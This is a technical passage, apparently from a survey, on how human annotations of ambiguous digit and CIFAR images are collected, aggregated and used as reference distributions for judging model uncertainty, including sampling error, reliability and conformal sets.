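Pavlovic and colleagues decided against asking for probabilities because cognitive science research has found that people are poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates. One study they cite found little general overconfidence when people chose between two answers, but a lot when they gave a numerical range for an unknown quantity. CIFAR-10S resembles the first task more than the second, because participants mostly weighed one label against another. So the evidence is a weaker objection to CIFAR-10S than it first appears, although it doesn't show that the participants' numbers were accurate.

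Collins and colleagues accept that people's probability judgements are biased and that "50%" may mean different things to different people, but they think it is still worth asking. An annotator who has to choose one label reports a certainty of 100%, which usually describes their doubt less accurately than a rough 70%. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) also says that annotators find it hard to give accurate probabilities, and proposes collecting one hard label and one more piece of information about each item.

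For CIFAR-10S, Collins and colleagues told participants to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond. Earlier research had found that people give more representative responses when asked to predict others' answers. The instruction also gives the numbers a concrete meaning, since 70% is 70 workers out of 100. However, a prediction of other people's answers is not a report of one's own doubt. Someone certain that the scrawl is a 4 may still expect 30 people in 100 to call it a 9, and someone torn between the two may expect everyone else to see a 4.

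CIFAR-10S therefore probably mixes each annotator's own doubt with their guess about how much others would disagree. This may not matter to researchers who only want to estimate the distribution of human judgments from fewer people, because they need a good guess about how 100 workers would answer. It matters more to researchers who want to compare a model's uncertainty with how unsure individual people felt.

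### A yes, no or unsure for every digit

Pavlovic and colleagues asked annotators ten yes-or-no questions about each image, one for each digit, instead of asking them to put a number on their uncertainty. Annotators could say yes to both 4 and 9, or no to all ten digits if the image looked like none of them, which a forced choice doesn't allow.

Pavlovic and colleagues decided against letting people tick every digit that seemed possible because of findings from survey research. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) summarise these findings for machine-learning researchers in *Position*. People answering surveys often settle for an acceptable answer to save effort, which is called satisficing. Eye-tracking studies show that they don't read every option in a "select all that apply" list. A separate yes-or-no question for each option makes it harder to skip any.

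Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* reports a large test of the two formats. In 2018, Pew asked 4,581 American adults about 12 unpleasant experiences, such as losing a job and struggling to find another. Half the respondents, chosen at random, ticked the experiences that applied to them on a list, and the other half answered yes or no to each. On average, the yes-or-no format raised the share of people reporting an experience by 8 percentage points. The share who reported being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman was 36% with the list and 52% with the yes-or-no questions.

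A higher share of yes answers isn't necessarily more accurate, because yes-or-no questions can encourage acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. Pew chose embarrassing or disheartening events because people are more likely to hide these than to invent them, so it could treat the higher figures as closer to the truth. That reasoning doesn't apply to digits, because people have no reason to hide that they see a 9. Extra yes answers could reflect either more careful looking or acquiescence.

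Pew also found that the format barely changed which experiences were most and least common. If the same is true of digit images, the format will have little effect on an image's most popular label but could noticeably change how much probability the other labels get, which is what a testbed for uncertainty needs. The size of the effect is hard to predict. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* describes a study in which the gap between the formats averaged 24 percentage points over 16 options, three times Pew's figure.

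Eckman and colleagues describe a labelling experiment by Kern and colleagues (2023) in which annotators marked tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Those who answered the two questions on separate screens applied both labels more often than those who saw them together, and models trained on their labels performed better. This is some evidence for asking about each class separately, although two questions about a tweet are much less work than ten about every digit.

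Pavlovic and colleagues recruited 480 annotators from France, Germany and the United States through Prolific. An appendix gives the number as 160, which is probably the figure for each country, since the dataset's 33,594 annotations come to about 70 per person for 480 people. Annotators had to speak their country's language as a first language and be fluent in English, the language of the instructions. The researchers chose three countries because handwriting differs between them. They thought, for example, that Americans and Europeans might disagree about whether some digits were a 1 or a 7, but they found no notable regional differences.

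The target was two annotators from each country per image. The actual number of annotators per image ranged from 3 to 10 because of how the platform assigned people and because some failed the attention checks. The median session lasted 14.59 minutes, which made the pay about £15.65 an hour.

If a typical session covered 70 images, each image took about 12.5 seconds, including time spent on instructions. Six annotators would then need about 75 seconds per image, less than in either CIFAR-10H or CIFAR-10S, although digits are also simpler than blurry photographs. With ten questions per image, each answer would have taken little more than a second. That is plenty of time to rule out a 5 when looking at a clean 1, but it suggests that annotators dismissed most classes at a glance, although the format is meant to encourage them to consider each one separately. Eckman and colleagues warn that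 people are most likely to choose the same option throughout when a long series of questions has identical response options.

### What "unsure" measures

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. Respondents with the least education were the most likely to choose the option. This was one of several findings that led survey researchers to think the option encourages people to avoid effort.

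More recent evidence is more favorable to offering a "don't know" option. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans on Prolific about eight political issues and offered "don't know" to a random half. People who knew less about politics chose it more often. Those who were offered it but still gave an opinion were more confident in their answer than people who were not offered it. This suggests that some people who would otherwise have guessed chose "don't know" instead. Offering the option changed estimates of public opinion on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points.

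Pavlovic and colleagues state that an "unsure" option does not encourage satisficing. They cite a review by Eckman and colleagues, who describe two labelling studies but call the results preliminary. In one study, fewer than 3% of the annotators who were offered "don't know" chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In the other, annotators marked text from some genres as uncertain more often, and a model also did worse on those genres. Annotators of the digits used the option far more. On average, 14% of an MNIST image's annotators chose "unsure" for at least one digit, compared with 42% of a synthetic image's annotators. The higher figure for the synthetic images is reassuring, because people who used the option only to save effort would have little reason to choose it three times as often for images designed to be ambiguous.

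The word "unsure" has no fixed meaning, however. One annotator may choose it at the slightest hesitation, and another only when two digits look equally likely. With about six people per image, one image could seem more doubtful than another just because its annotators were more cautious. Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries ignore these differences. Since each person judged about 70 images, a researcher could estimate how readily each one chose "unsure" and adjust for it. But that would require the individual answers, and the fields that Pavlovic and colleagues list for the public dataset contain only summaries for each image.

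Pavlovic and colleagues also recorded response times and calculated how closely their measures of uncertainty agree. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the images and equal 1 when the rankings are identical.

| Measures compared | MNIST | Synthetic digits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators unsure, and entropy of the soft label | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Share of annotators unsure, and response time | 0.40 | 0.49 |
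| Entropy of the soft label, and response time | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The two measures partly come from the same clicks, so the correlation of 0.76 is less impressive than it looks. If an annotator answers "yes" to the 4 and "unsure" to the 9, the soft label gives the 9 some probability, which raises the label's entropy. The correlation is imperfect partly because an annotator who answers "unsure" to the 4 and "no" to everything else expresses doubt but still puts all the probability on the 4.

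Response time provides a more independent check. People tended to take longer over images that they and others marked "unsure", which is evidence that the option captures real hesitation. But the correlations, between 0.34 and 0.49, are too weak for the measures to replace one another. People can be slow because they are distracted, or answer "unsure" quickly because they see at once that a digit is ambiguous. The correlations might also be weaker among difficult images alone, since the testbed deliberately includes easy ones, on which people are both fast and sure.

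### Instructions and examples

Showing annotators examples could help make "unsure" mean the same thing to everyone, but Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately left out examples of how to label uncertain digits. Eckman and colleagues report that annotators sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in their instructions, which can make models look better than they are. In surveys, examples help people remember things they might have left out, but if all the examples are common, people tend to omit less common things.

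Showing annotators an example of a "properly" uncertain digit would partly decide the result in advance. If the instructions showed an open-topped 4 with "unsure" marked for 9, annotators would probably hesitate more over open-topped 4s, and the reference distribution would reflect the researchers' opinion. Without examples, each annotator applies a personal threshold, so the judgements are independent but harder to compare. A possible compromise is to explain in words when to choose "unsure" and show no pictures. Survey researchers test such wording on a few people before the main study, often for weeks, and Eckman and colleagues recommend the same for labelling.

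The order of the images can also affect people's answers. Eckman and colleagues describe contrast effects, in which a very hateful post makes later posts seem milder. They also describe evidence that annotators flag fewer tweets as they work through a set. A messy digit might similarly make the next one look clear. Collins and colleagues randomized the order of both images and labels, which does not remove such effects but prevents one order from influencing every annotator in the same way.

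### Exclusions that may remove real variation

Researchers exclude some annotators to keep careless answers out of the data, but a badly chosen rule also removes people who sincerely see an image differently.

Pavlovic and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier Prolific tasks. They also included three unambiguous digits in the task and excluded anyone who got even one wrong. This is a sensible test because people can pass it without agreeing about the ambiguous digits. But someone who occasionally slips and reads 95% of unambiguous digits correctly has only an 86% chance of getting all three right. The remaining annotators may therefore be more careful than the general public, which matters if the testbed is supposed to represent people in general. Pavlovic and colleagues kept all other answers except some from one person whose screen had failed,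 so that other researchers could study how to separate noise from real variation.

Collins and colleagues instead looked for contradictory or incomplete answers. They excluded participants who, more than twice, gave a probability outside the permitted range, ruled out a label they had also called likely, or gave no probability for their first choice. They also required 75% agreement with the original CIFAR-10 labels from participants who had made such an error only once. They never excluded anyone for low agreement alone, because that would have meant assuming the original labels were right.

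Participants chose the original label as most probable about 84% of the time, compared with 95% in CIFAR-10H. Collins and colleagues attribute the difference to their more lenient rule, but the choice of images probably matters more, since CIFAR-10S consists mostly of photographs people had already disagreed about.

Scores based on agreement are riskier. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that rates each annotator by combining self-agreement and average agreement with others, using weights the researcher sets. Suppose one annotator always reads a certain shape as a 1 and everyone else reads it as a 7. Any weight on agreement with others lowers this person's score, even if many people outside the sample share the habit. Putting all the weight on self-agreement avoids this, but rewards someone who carelessly chooses the same answer every time.

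### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can measure self-agreement only if they show people the same item twice, and few do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported self-agreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found the practice just as rare among the practitioners it interviewed, one of whom said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

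For their own test, Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 items from each of four language datasets, choosing ones on which the original annotators had disagreed, and asked each participant to label them twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included deciding whether a text was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. The 16 people who completed both rounds gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. The figure ranged from 69.2% for judging sentiment to 80.5% for deciding whether a phrase refers to something.

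Different annotators agreed with each other 66.7% of the time, only 7.5 percentage points less often than annotators agreed with their own earlier answers. If everyone's answer to an item were a random draw from the same distribution, the two rates would be equal. Lasting differences between people, such as in taste or interpretation, would make self-agreement higher, as would remembering the first answer. The gap is therefore a rough guide to how much of the disagreement was lasting. On these items, much of what a dataset would record as disagreement between people may have been variation within each person. The sample is small and the items were unusually contentious, so the proportion could be quite different for digits.

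A person who is torn between two labels may choose differently on different days, so repeating a question could reveal their doubt without asking them to report it. But inattention can also make their answers change. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate subjective items from ambiguous ones by combining people's agreement with each other and their agreement with their own earlier answers. People would disagree with each other on both kinds of item, but would change their own answers only on the ambiguous ones. Two researchers sorted the items by hand to check this, but they agreed poorly with each other, and their labels did not explain the agreement rates.

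In two studies, how consistently people repeated their own judgments depended on what they were asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a five-point scale, then rated 24 of the pairs again with the order reversed. They gave the same rating to 16 to 19 of those pairs, depending on the kind of similarity, and no rating changed by more than one point. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators marked errors in spoken descriptions of videos. Their self-agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.19 for missing names to 0.66 for phrasing borrowed from English.

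Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but often changed the labels. Three families of language models showed no such consistent pattern, and Shvets suggests that annotations with suspiciously stable labels may have come from a model. One expert is too few to support a general test for model-written annotations.

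For image testbeds, the best evidence of how consistently people answer comes from the repeated photographs in CIFAR-10S. When people saw a photograph again, about 93% kept the same most probable label, and those who did changed its probability by an average of 6%. Abercrombie and colleagues found much lower consistency, at 74.2%, but the CIFAR-10S repeats came in the same session, when people could still remember their first answers. People became less consistent after longer delays in both of the studies in Abercrombie and colleagues' review that varied the delay. The digit testbed has no comparable figure, so it is unknown how many of its annotators would give the same answers two weeks later.

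## Combining the answers and measuring their error

Researchers turn several people's answers about an image into a reference distribution in two steps. They convert each person's answers into probabilities, then average over people. If annotator m gives class k the probability pₖᵐ, the soft label from M annotators is

rₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₖᵐ

When each person names a single label, as in CIFAR-10H, every pₖᵐ is 0 or 1 and rₖ is the share of votes for class k. The digit testbed's answers of "yes", "no" and "unsure" must first be converted to numbers, and Pavlovic and colleagues publish soft labels for two conversion rules.

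### One image under two weighting schemes

Under equal weighting, "yes" and "unsure" both count as 1. Under uncertainty weighting, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5. In both schemes "no" counts as 0, and the researchers divide each annotator's weights by their sum so that everyone contributes a total probability of 1. Suppose three people judge the scrawled digit:

| Annotator | Answers | Equal weights (4, 9) | Half weight for "unsure" (4, 9) | Share of options marked "unsure" |
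|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes to 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| B | Yes to 4, unsure about 9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.667, 0.333 | 1/11 |
| C | Unsure about 4 and 9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2/11 |
| Average | | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.722, 0.278 | 0.091 |

Only B's contribution changes. C's two half weights become 0.5 and 0.5 after the division, as if C had said "yes" to both digits. The choice of scheme therefore matters only for annotators who mix "yes" and "unsure". In this example, the change of scheme lowers the entropy from 0.92 to 0.85 bits. Across the testbed, ranking the images by entropy gives almost the same order with either kind of soft label, with a Spearman correlation of 0.999 for MNIST and 0.996 for the synthetic digits.

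The division has a worse effect on a lone "unsure". Its weight of 0.5, divided by itself, becomes 1, the same as A's firm "yes". Three people who were unsure about the 4 and said "no" to everything else would produce a soft label with an entropy of 0, although all three had doubts.

That is why Pavlovic and colleagues store doubt separately, as two scores. The first, mean doubt, is the average of the table's last column, here 0.091. They divide by 11 options because they count "not a digit" as a class, although annotators could mark "unsure" only for the ten digits. The second is the share of annotators who were unsure about at least one digit, here two of three, or 0.667. Mean doubt averages 0.025 over the MNIST images and 0.076 over the synthetic ones. Combined with the shares of unsure annotators, these figures imply that annotators who were unsure at all marked about two digits each as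 unsure.

### Answers that fit no class

An annotator who says "no" to all ten digits has no weights to divide, so Pavlovic and colleagues give that person's whole probability to an eleventh class, called NaN, for images that resemble no digit. If five people see a 4 and the sixth sees no digit, the soft label is 0.833 for the 4 and 0.167 for NaN. A classifier with ten outputs can't reproduce this label. The researcher has to either add an eleventh output or drop the NaN class and rescale the rest, which would raise the 4 to 1 in this example, as if all six people had seen it.

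CIFAR-10S has the opposite problem, because its annotators could leave some probability unassigned. Collins and colleagues tried spreading the remainder evenly over all the other classes, or only over those the annotator had not ruled out. If an annotator named two classes and left 10% unassigned, the first rule would give the other eight 1.25% each. If the annotator had ruled out all but two of those eight, the second rule would give those two 5% each. The published labels use the second rule. When an annotator is 70% sure of one class, it leaves 30% for others, whereas the digit testbed's division would remove that doubt.

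Some annotators assigned the full 100% to one or two classes but did not rule out all the others. Collins and colleagues assumed that these annotators still thought the classes they had not ruled out were possible, and reserved a fraction of 0.1 for them. They tried seven values and chose the one that worked best for training networks. This is reasonable for training labels but less so for a reference distribution, because some of the probability a model has to match comes from a tuned constant rather than from the annotators' answers.

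### What an average can hide

Suppose everyone in France reads a shape as a 1 and everyone in the United States reads it as a 7. With equal numbers from each country, the average is 0.5 for each digit, which hides the split by nationality. The digit testbed showed no notable regional differences overall, but two annotators per country are too few to reveal such a split on a single image. Even if readers in both countries were equally divided between the two digits, the two French annotators would choose one digit and the two Americans the other about one time in eight. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures polarisation between groups of annotators, puts the number needed for a reasonably reliable estimate at up to 20 per item, and found that some unreliability remains however many people take part.

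Careless answers distort the entropy more in small groups. If five people correctly see a 4 and a sixth clicks 7 by accident, the entropy of their answers rises from 0 to 0.65 bits. One slip among 51 people would raise it to only 0.14 bits.

A traditional remedy is to estimate each annotator's error rate and give less weight to unreliable ones. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, warns against using such models when the disagreement is of interest. Many, including Dawid and Skene's classic model, assume that each item has one true label, so they treat disagreement as error and concentrate the probability on a single class. Plain averaging keeps both the disagreement and the mistakes. Collins and colleagues used it for CIFAR-10S and suggested that later work account for differences in annotators' expertise and trustworthiness.

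### Sampling error

Even with perfectly careful annotators, a different six people would have given somewhat different answers. If a share p of the population would choose a label, and n people each name one label independently, the standard error of the observed share is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The table applies this to two images. On the first, 90% of people would say 4 and 10% would say 9. On the second, the split is 60 to 40.

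| Annotators | Standard error, 90/10 image | Chance that all agree, 90/10 image | Average entropy, 90/10 image (true value 0.47) | Standard error, 60/40 image | Average entropy, 60/40 image (true value 0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 53% | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 51 | 0.04 | 0.5% | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.003% | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

Six annotators will all agree on the first image more than half the time, even though one person in ten sees a different digit. This matters because Pavlovic and colleagues divide their images into those with and without disagreement. The group without disagreement holds 60% of the MNIST images and 19% of the synthetic ones. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, everyone would agree on 600 and people would split 90 to 10 on each of the other 400. With six annotators, about 213 of those 400 would be placed in the group without disagreement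 and make up 26% of it. With 51 annotators, only about two would. Even if 39% of people would dissent on an image, six annotators would still all agree about 5% of the time.

Chance also affects which images are in the group, because the number of annotators varied. For an image with a 90/10 split, all four annotators agree 66% of the time, and all eight agree 43%. The testbed has 341 images with four annotators and 271 with eight.

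The majority label is uncertain too. On the 60/40 image, six annotators would favour the less popular digit 18% of the time and split evenly another 28%. With 51 annotators, it would still win about 7% of the time. Some of the mode shifts in the synthetic digits may therefore reflect who happened to be asked rather than a real difference between the synthetic label and what most people see.

Small samples also make entropy too low on average. The entropy curve is concave, so overstating the disagreement raises the estimate less than understating it by the same amount lowers it. On the 90/10 image, six annotators give an entropy of 0 when they all agree and 0.65 bits when one dissents. The average over all possible outcomes is 0.34 bits, below the true 0.47. The shortfall is roughly (c − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits, where c is the number of classes that people would use. Adding this back reduces the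 error, but the researcher has to know c, and six unanimous answers include only one class.

Another option is to add a small imaginary vote to every class before computing the shares. If all six people say 4 and the researcher adds a tenth of a vote to each of the ten digits, 4 gets a share of 6.1/7, or 0.87, and each other digit gets about 0.014. Kohli tested this on training labels made from ten ChaosNLI votes per item. The resulting network predicted people's label distributions almost as well as one trained on 100 votes. But the imaginary votes did not significantly improve its ability to tell which items people disagreed about, since every item got the same ones.

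Annotators who can spread their probability over several classes usually vary less than annotators who have to choose one, so six of them give a smaller standard error than the table shows. If everyone reported 51% and 49%, a single annotator would be enough. Each annotator also judged many digits, and a very cautious one would shift the estimates for all of them in the same direction, so the errors on different images are not fully independent.

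### How noisy references weaken correlations

Auditors often correlate a model's uncertainty with people's across all the images. Noise in either measure pulls the result towards zero:

r(observed) = r(true) × √( R(human) × R(model) )

R is a measure's reliability, the share of its variation across images that reflects real differences between them. It is also the expected correlation between the original measurements and a repeat with new annotators.

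In Kohli's subsamples of ChaosNLI, entropy computed from 3, 10 and 20 votes correlated at 0.44, 0.74 and 0.85 with entropy from all 100. If the 100-vote entropy is close to the truth, squaring these correlations gives reliabilities of about 0.19, 0.55 and 0.72. A model that gives the same output every time has a reliability of 1. If its uncertainty had a true correlation of 0.8 with human entropy, an auditor would observe a correlation of about 0.35 with three annotators, 0.59 with ten and 0.68 with twenty. If the model's uncertainty were instead estimated from a few repeated outputs and had a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation with ten annotators would fall to 0.56.

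In one of Kohli's checks, the entropy of a network trained on hard labels had a correlation of 0.487 with human entropy computed from 100 votes, but 0.425 with that of a held-out group of 20 annotators. The formula predicts 0.487 × 0.85, or 0.41, so the smaller reference group accounts for the whole drop.

These reliabilities can't be carried over to the digits. ChaosNLI selected contested items, so the differences between items are small compared with the noise. The digit testbed's images range from obvious to unreadable, so six annotators should distinguish them more reliably. The formula is also only approximate for entropy, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to the true values.

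Researchers can estimate reliability by randomly splitting each image's annotators into two halves and correlating the halves' scores. If that correlation is r, the reliability R of the full group is about 2r / (1 + r), so halves that correlate at 0.6 imply a reliability of 0.75. Dividing the observed correlation between model and human scores by √R estimates the true correlation. Splitting the annotators requires individual answers, which the public version of the digit testbed does not list. Without the correction, auditors can still rank models scored on the same images, since noise in the human scores weakens all their correlations by the same factor. Comparing a correlation from a testbed with six annotators per image with one from a testbed with 100 is much riskier, because that factor may differ between them.

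### The human ceiling

If the reference is noisy, even a perfect model will not get a perfect score. Researchers therefore often compare a model's score with the human ceiling, which is the score one sample of people gets when judged against another.

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan and colleagues constructed an imaginary classifier from about 1,500 ChaosNLI items. For each item, they drew 20 of the 100 votes at random and used the vote shares as the classifier's predictions. They described this classifier as being as good as it realistically gets. They made a second one in the same way and measured how far each one's predictions were from the shares in the full 100 votes. Their measure was half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

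The two human samples had nearly the same pattern of errors across items, with a KL divergence of 0.004 between their error histograms (0 means the histograms are identical). For RoBERTa, a language model trained on a related dataset, the divergence from the first human sample was 0.688. A standard adjustment that softens a model's probabilities reduced it only to 0.611. These divergences compare how errors are distributed over items. RoBERTa's average distance from the 100 votes, which compares its labels with people's directly, fell from 0.26 to 0.22 after the adjustment. Without the human samples, it would be hard to judge whether 0.22 was good.

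The 20 votes were among the 100 they were compared with, which makes the human samples look slightly more accurate than they should. On an item where the 100 people split 60 to 40, the average distance would be about 0.08, compared with about 0.10 if the 20 votes had come from different people. The gap between people and RoBERTa is far too large for this to matter, but it could change the result of a close comparison.

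The ceiling also depends on how many people are in each sample. If a researcher split six annotators of digit images into two groups of three, the groups would differ by 0.30 on average on a 60/40 image, so even a mediocre model could reach the ceiling. A model can also exceed the ceiling. One that had learned the human judgment distribution exactly would beat a sample of 20 people, because its predictions would contain no sampling error.

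### More annotators or more items?

With a fixed budget, asking more people about each image means using fewer images. For some purposes this is a bad trade. Suppose a researcher wants the average of some score over N items with K answers each. If s² is the variance of the true scores between items and w² is the variance between answers to the same item, the variance of the average is

( s² + w²/K ) / N = ( K s² + w² ) / (NK)

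For a fixed total of NK answers, this is smallest when K is 1, so it is best to ask one person about each item. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a related result in *Don’t Label Twice*, showing that to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers, it is better to label more items once than fewer items repeatedly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

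But the formula assumes that the score for each item is right on average, however few people answer. Entropy estimated from six people's answers is too low on average. On 90/10 images it averages 0.34 bits instead of 0.47, however many images the testbed has. Distances between distributions have a similar problem, because noise in the reference increases them. A testbed that uses such scores needs enough people per item to make this bias tolerable before adding items helps more than adding people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between estimating a distribution of human answers and recovering a single true label.

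Simulations broadly support this, although the recommended numbers vary widely. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues generated artificial ratings that resembled real ratings of toxic and offensive posts. They compared two simulated models, one that rated posts just as people did and a slightly distorted copy of it. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to tell the two apart by their average distance from people's mean rating. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more than adding raters.

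*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to labels and tried totals of 100 to 50,000 answers. In its simulation of a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, detecting a difference in accuracy took 1,000 answers, with one per conversation. Detecting a difference in the distance between label distributions took only 500, with 80 per conversation. *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), by Korn and Welty, two of the same researchers, concludes that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten.

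The second result should not be taken as a general rule, since 500 answers at 80 per conversation cover only six conversations. Six are enough in the simulation because the worse model has the same kind of flaw everywhere. A real model may fail only on certain pairs of digits, which six images would probably miss. The choice of statistic also matters. For the same 500 answers, Pandita and colleagues got the narrowest confidence interval with seven answers per conversation. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), switching to a different resampling method raised the budget needed for several scores from 500 answers to 2,500.

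There is less evidence on the minimum number of items. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for testing whether language models can replace human annotators, recommends at least 100 items. Across 20 datasets, models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100, and adding more items mainly made the score more precise.

Training labels can be noisier than reference labels, because a network learns from many items. Kohli trained networks on ChaosNLI labels made from 3 to 100 votes per item and always tested them against all 100. Three votes gave 81% of the improvement that 100 votes gave in matching people's label distributions, and ten gave 91%. For ranking items by how much people disagreed, the figures were 51% and 74%, and 20 votes gave 89%. A dataset of safety ratings showed the same pattern. Kohli expects the exact thresholds to differ in other tasks, particularly those with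 more than three classes.

This supports the finding of Pavlovic and colleagues that about six annotators per image are enough for soft labels to improve training, but it doesn't show that six are enough to test the result. With the same total number of answers, 20 people could have judged each of the 830 images in their test sets, leaving between three and four answers per image for the rest.

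## Reading a model's uncertainty and scoring the match

To compare a model with a reference distribution, an auditor has to measure the model's uncertainty about each item and then score how closely it matches people's. There are several ways to do each, and the choice of methods can determine which of two models scores better.

### Class probabilities

An image classifier computes a number called a logit for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. If zₖ is the logit for class k, its probability is

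fₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. The classifier computes these probabilities for every image anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing. An auditor can keep the whole list, take the highest probability as the model's confidence, or compute the entropy. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, divide the entropy by log K, its maximum for K classes. The result always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to compare datasets with different numbers of classes.

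A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose a model gives 90% to the 4 and 10% to the 9, which is odds of 9 to 1. At T = 2 the odds become the square root of that, 3 to 1, so the output is 75% and 25%. At T = 0.5 the odds are 81 to 1, and the output is about 99% and 1%. The most probable class is the same at every temperature. How uncertain a model looks on average therefore depends partly on a setting that researchers can change after training.

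With three or more classes, the temperature can also change which of two items looks more uncertain. Suppose one item has probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and another has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. At T = 1, the second item has the higher entropy, 1.37 bits compared with about 1 bit for the first. At T = 0.5, the first item still has about 1 bit, but the second has 0.87.

### Several models or several passes

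Auditors can also compare several networks, as researchers do to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but training each one separately multiplies the training compute by the number of networks. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, though it must have been trained with dropout. The network processes the same image several times, with a random selection of its units switched off each time. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for language models and rates both approaches as computationally demanding. Both also require access to the model's internals.

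Several networks can be summarised by treating each one's most probable class as a vote and computing the entropy of the votes. This loses the same information as a forced choice does with people. If eight networks all give 0.6 to the 4 and 0.4 to the 9, they all vote for the 4, and the entropy of their votes is 0. Singh and Pakrashi also use the subtraction that estimates epistemic uncertainty, which gives 0 here too because the networks do not differ. The average of their entropies, 0.97 bits, does show that each network is uncertain.

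Singh and Pakrashi also sort images by whether all the annotators agree and whether all eight of their networks agree. This is easy to understand, but unanimity is much harder to reach in a large group. If 98% of people would give an image the same label, eight people would all agree 85% of the time, but the 51 annotators of a typical CIFAR-10H image would do so only 36% of the time. Some images will therefore divide the annotators but not the networks simply because there are more annotators. Drawing eight human votes at random for each image would make the comparison fairer.

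### Answer letters, repeated samples and stated probabilities

Auditors often give language models each item as a multiple-choice question. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, did this with 13 vision-language models, asking whether a statement followed from a caption or an image. They assigned a letter to each of the three possible labels, read the model's logits for those letters as its next word, and converted them into probabilities that add up to 1. This takes one pass per item, but it requires access to the logits, which some commercial services don't provide.

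The conversion hides any probability the model gives to words that are not answer letters. If a model gives 0.3 to A, 0.1 each to B and C, and 0.5 to other words, the auditor records 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A model that gives 0.6 to A, 0.2 each to B and C, and nothing to other words has the same record.

Language models also tend to favour certain letters or positions, whatever the question. Riedler and colleagues therefore matched letters to labels at random for each item. This stops the bias from favouring one label across the dataset, but the bias can still distort the item-level probabilities that a testbed compares. Averaging over several orders of the labels would reduce the distortion, but each extra order would require another pass.

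An auditor who can see only a model's answers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If ten samples contain six 4s and four 9s, the estimated probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.15, the same as for ten human votes. More samples are cheaper than more annotators, but with only ten, a class to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 will fail to appear 35% of the time, and its estimated probability will then be 0. The estimates also depend heavily on temperature. At a temperature near 0, the model gives its most probable answer almost every time, so the auditor would find little or no uncertainty.

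Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia questions, school mathematics and programming. Two methods that measure how much repeated answers agree did best overall, although results varied with the task and whether the model reasoned before answering. Because these tasks have correct answers, the comparison tests how well each method identifies likely mistakes. It does not show which method best matches disagreement between people.

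The simplest approach is to ask the model for a probability, which requires only one short answer and no access to the model's internals. The wording of the question determines what the number means. "How likely is it that your answer is right?" asks for confidence, whereas "What percentage of people would call this a 4?" asks for a label frequency. Ou and colleagues object that a model's judgment of its own uncertainty mixes gaps in its knowledge with variation caused by the prompt. Prompt wording also affects answer letters and repeated samples, because a paraphrase can change next-word probabilities even when the model and its settings stay the same. Auditors can check this by repeating the test with several wordings, but each one requires another full run.

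### The size of a conformal set

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible labels, and the size of the set measures the model's uncertainty. The auditor needs labelled calibration items that the model has not trained on. In the version that Riedler and colleagues use, each calibration item gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gives to its correct label. With 99 items and a target of 90%, the auditor takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new item, the set includes every label whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

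Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so a class needs a probability of at least 0.15 to enter the set. A digit to which the model assigns 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9 gets a set of both labels, while a digit assigned 0.95 for 4 gets a set with only that label. If new items resemble the calibration items, the sets will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average.

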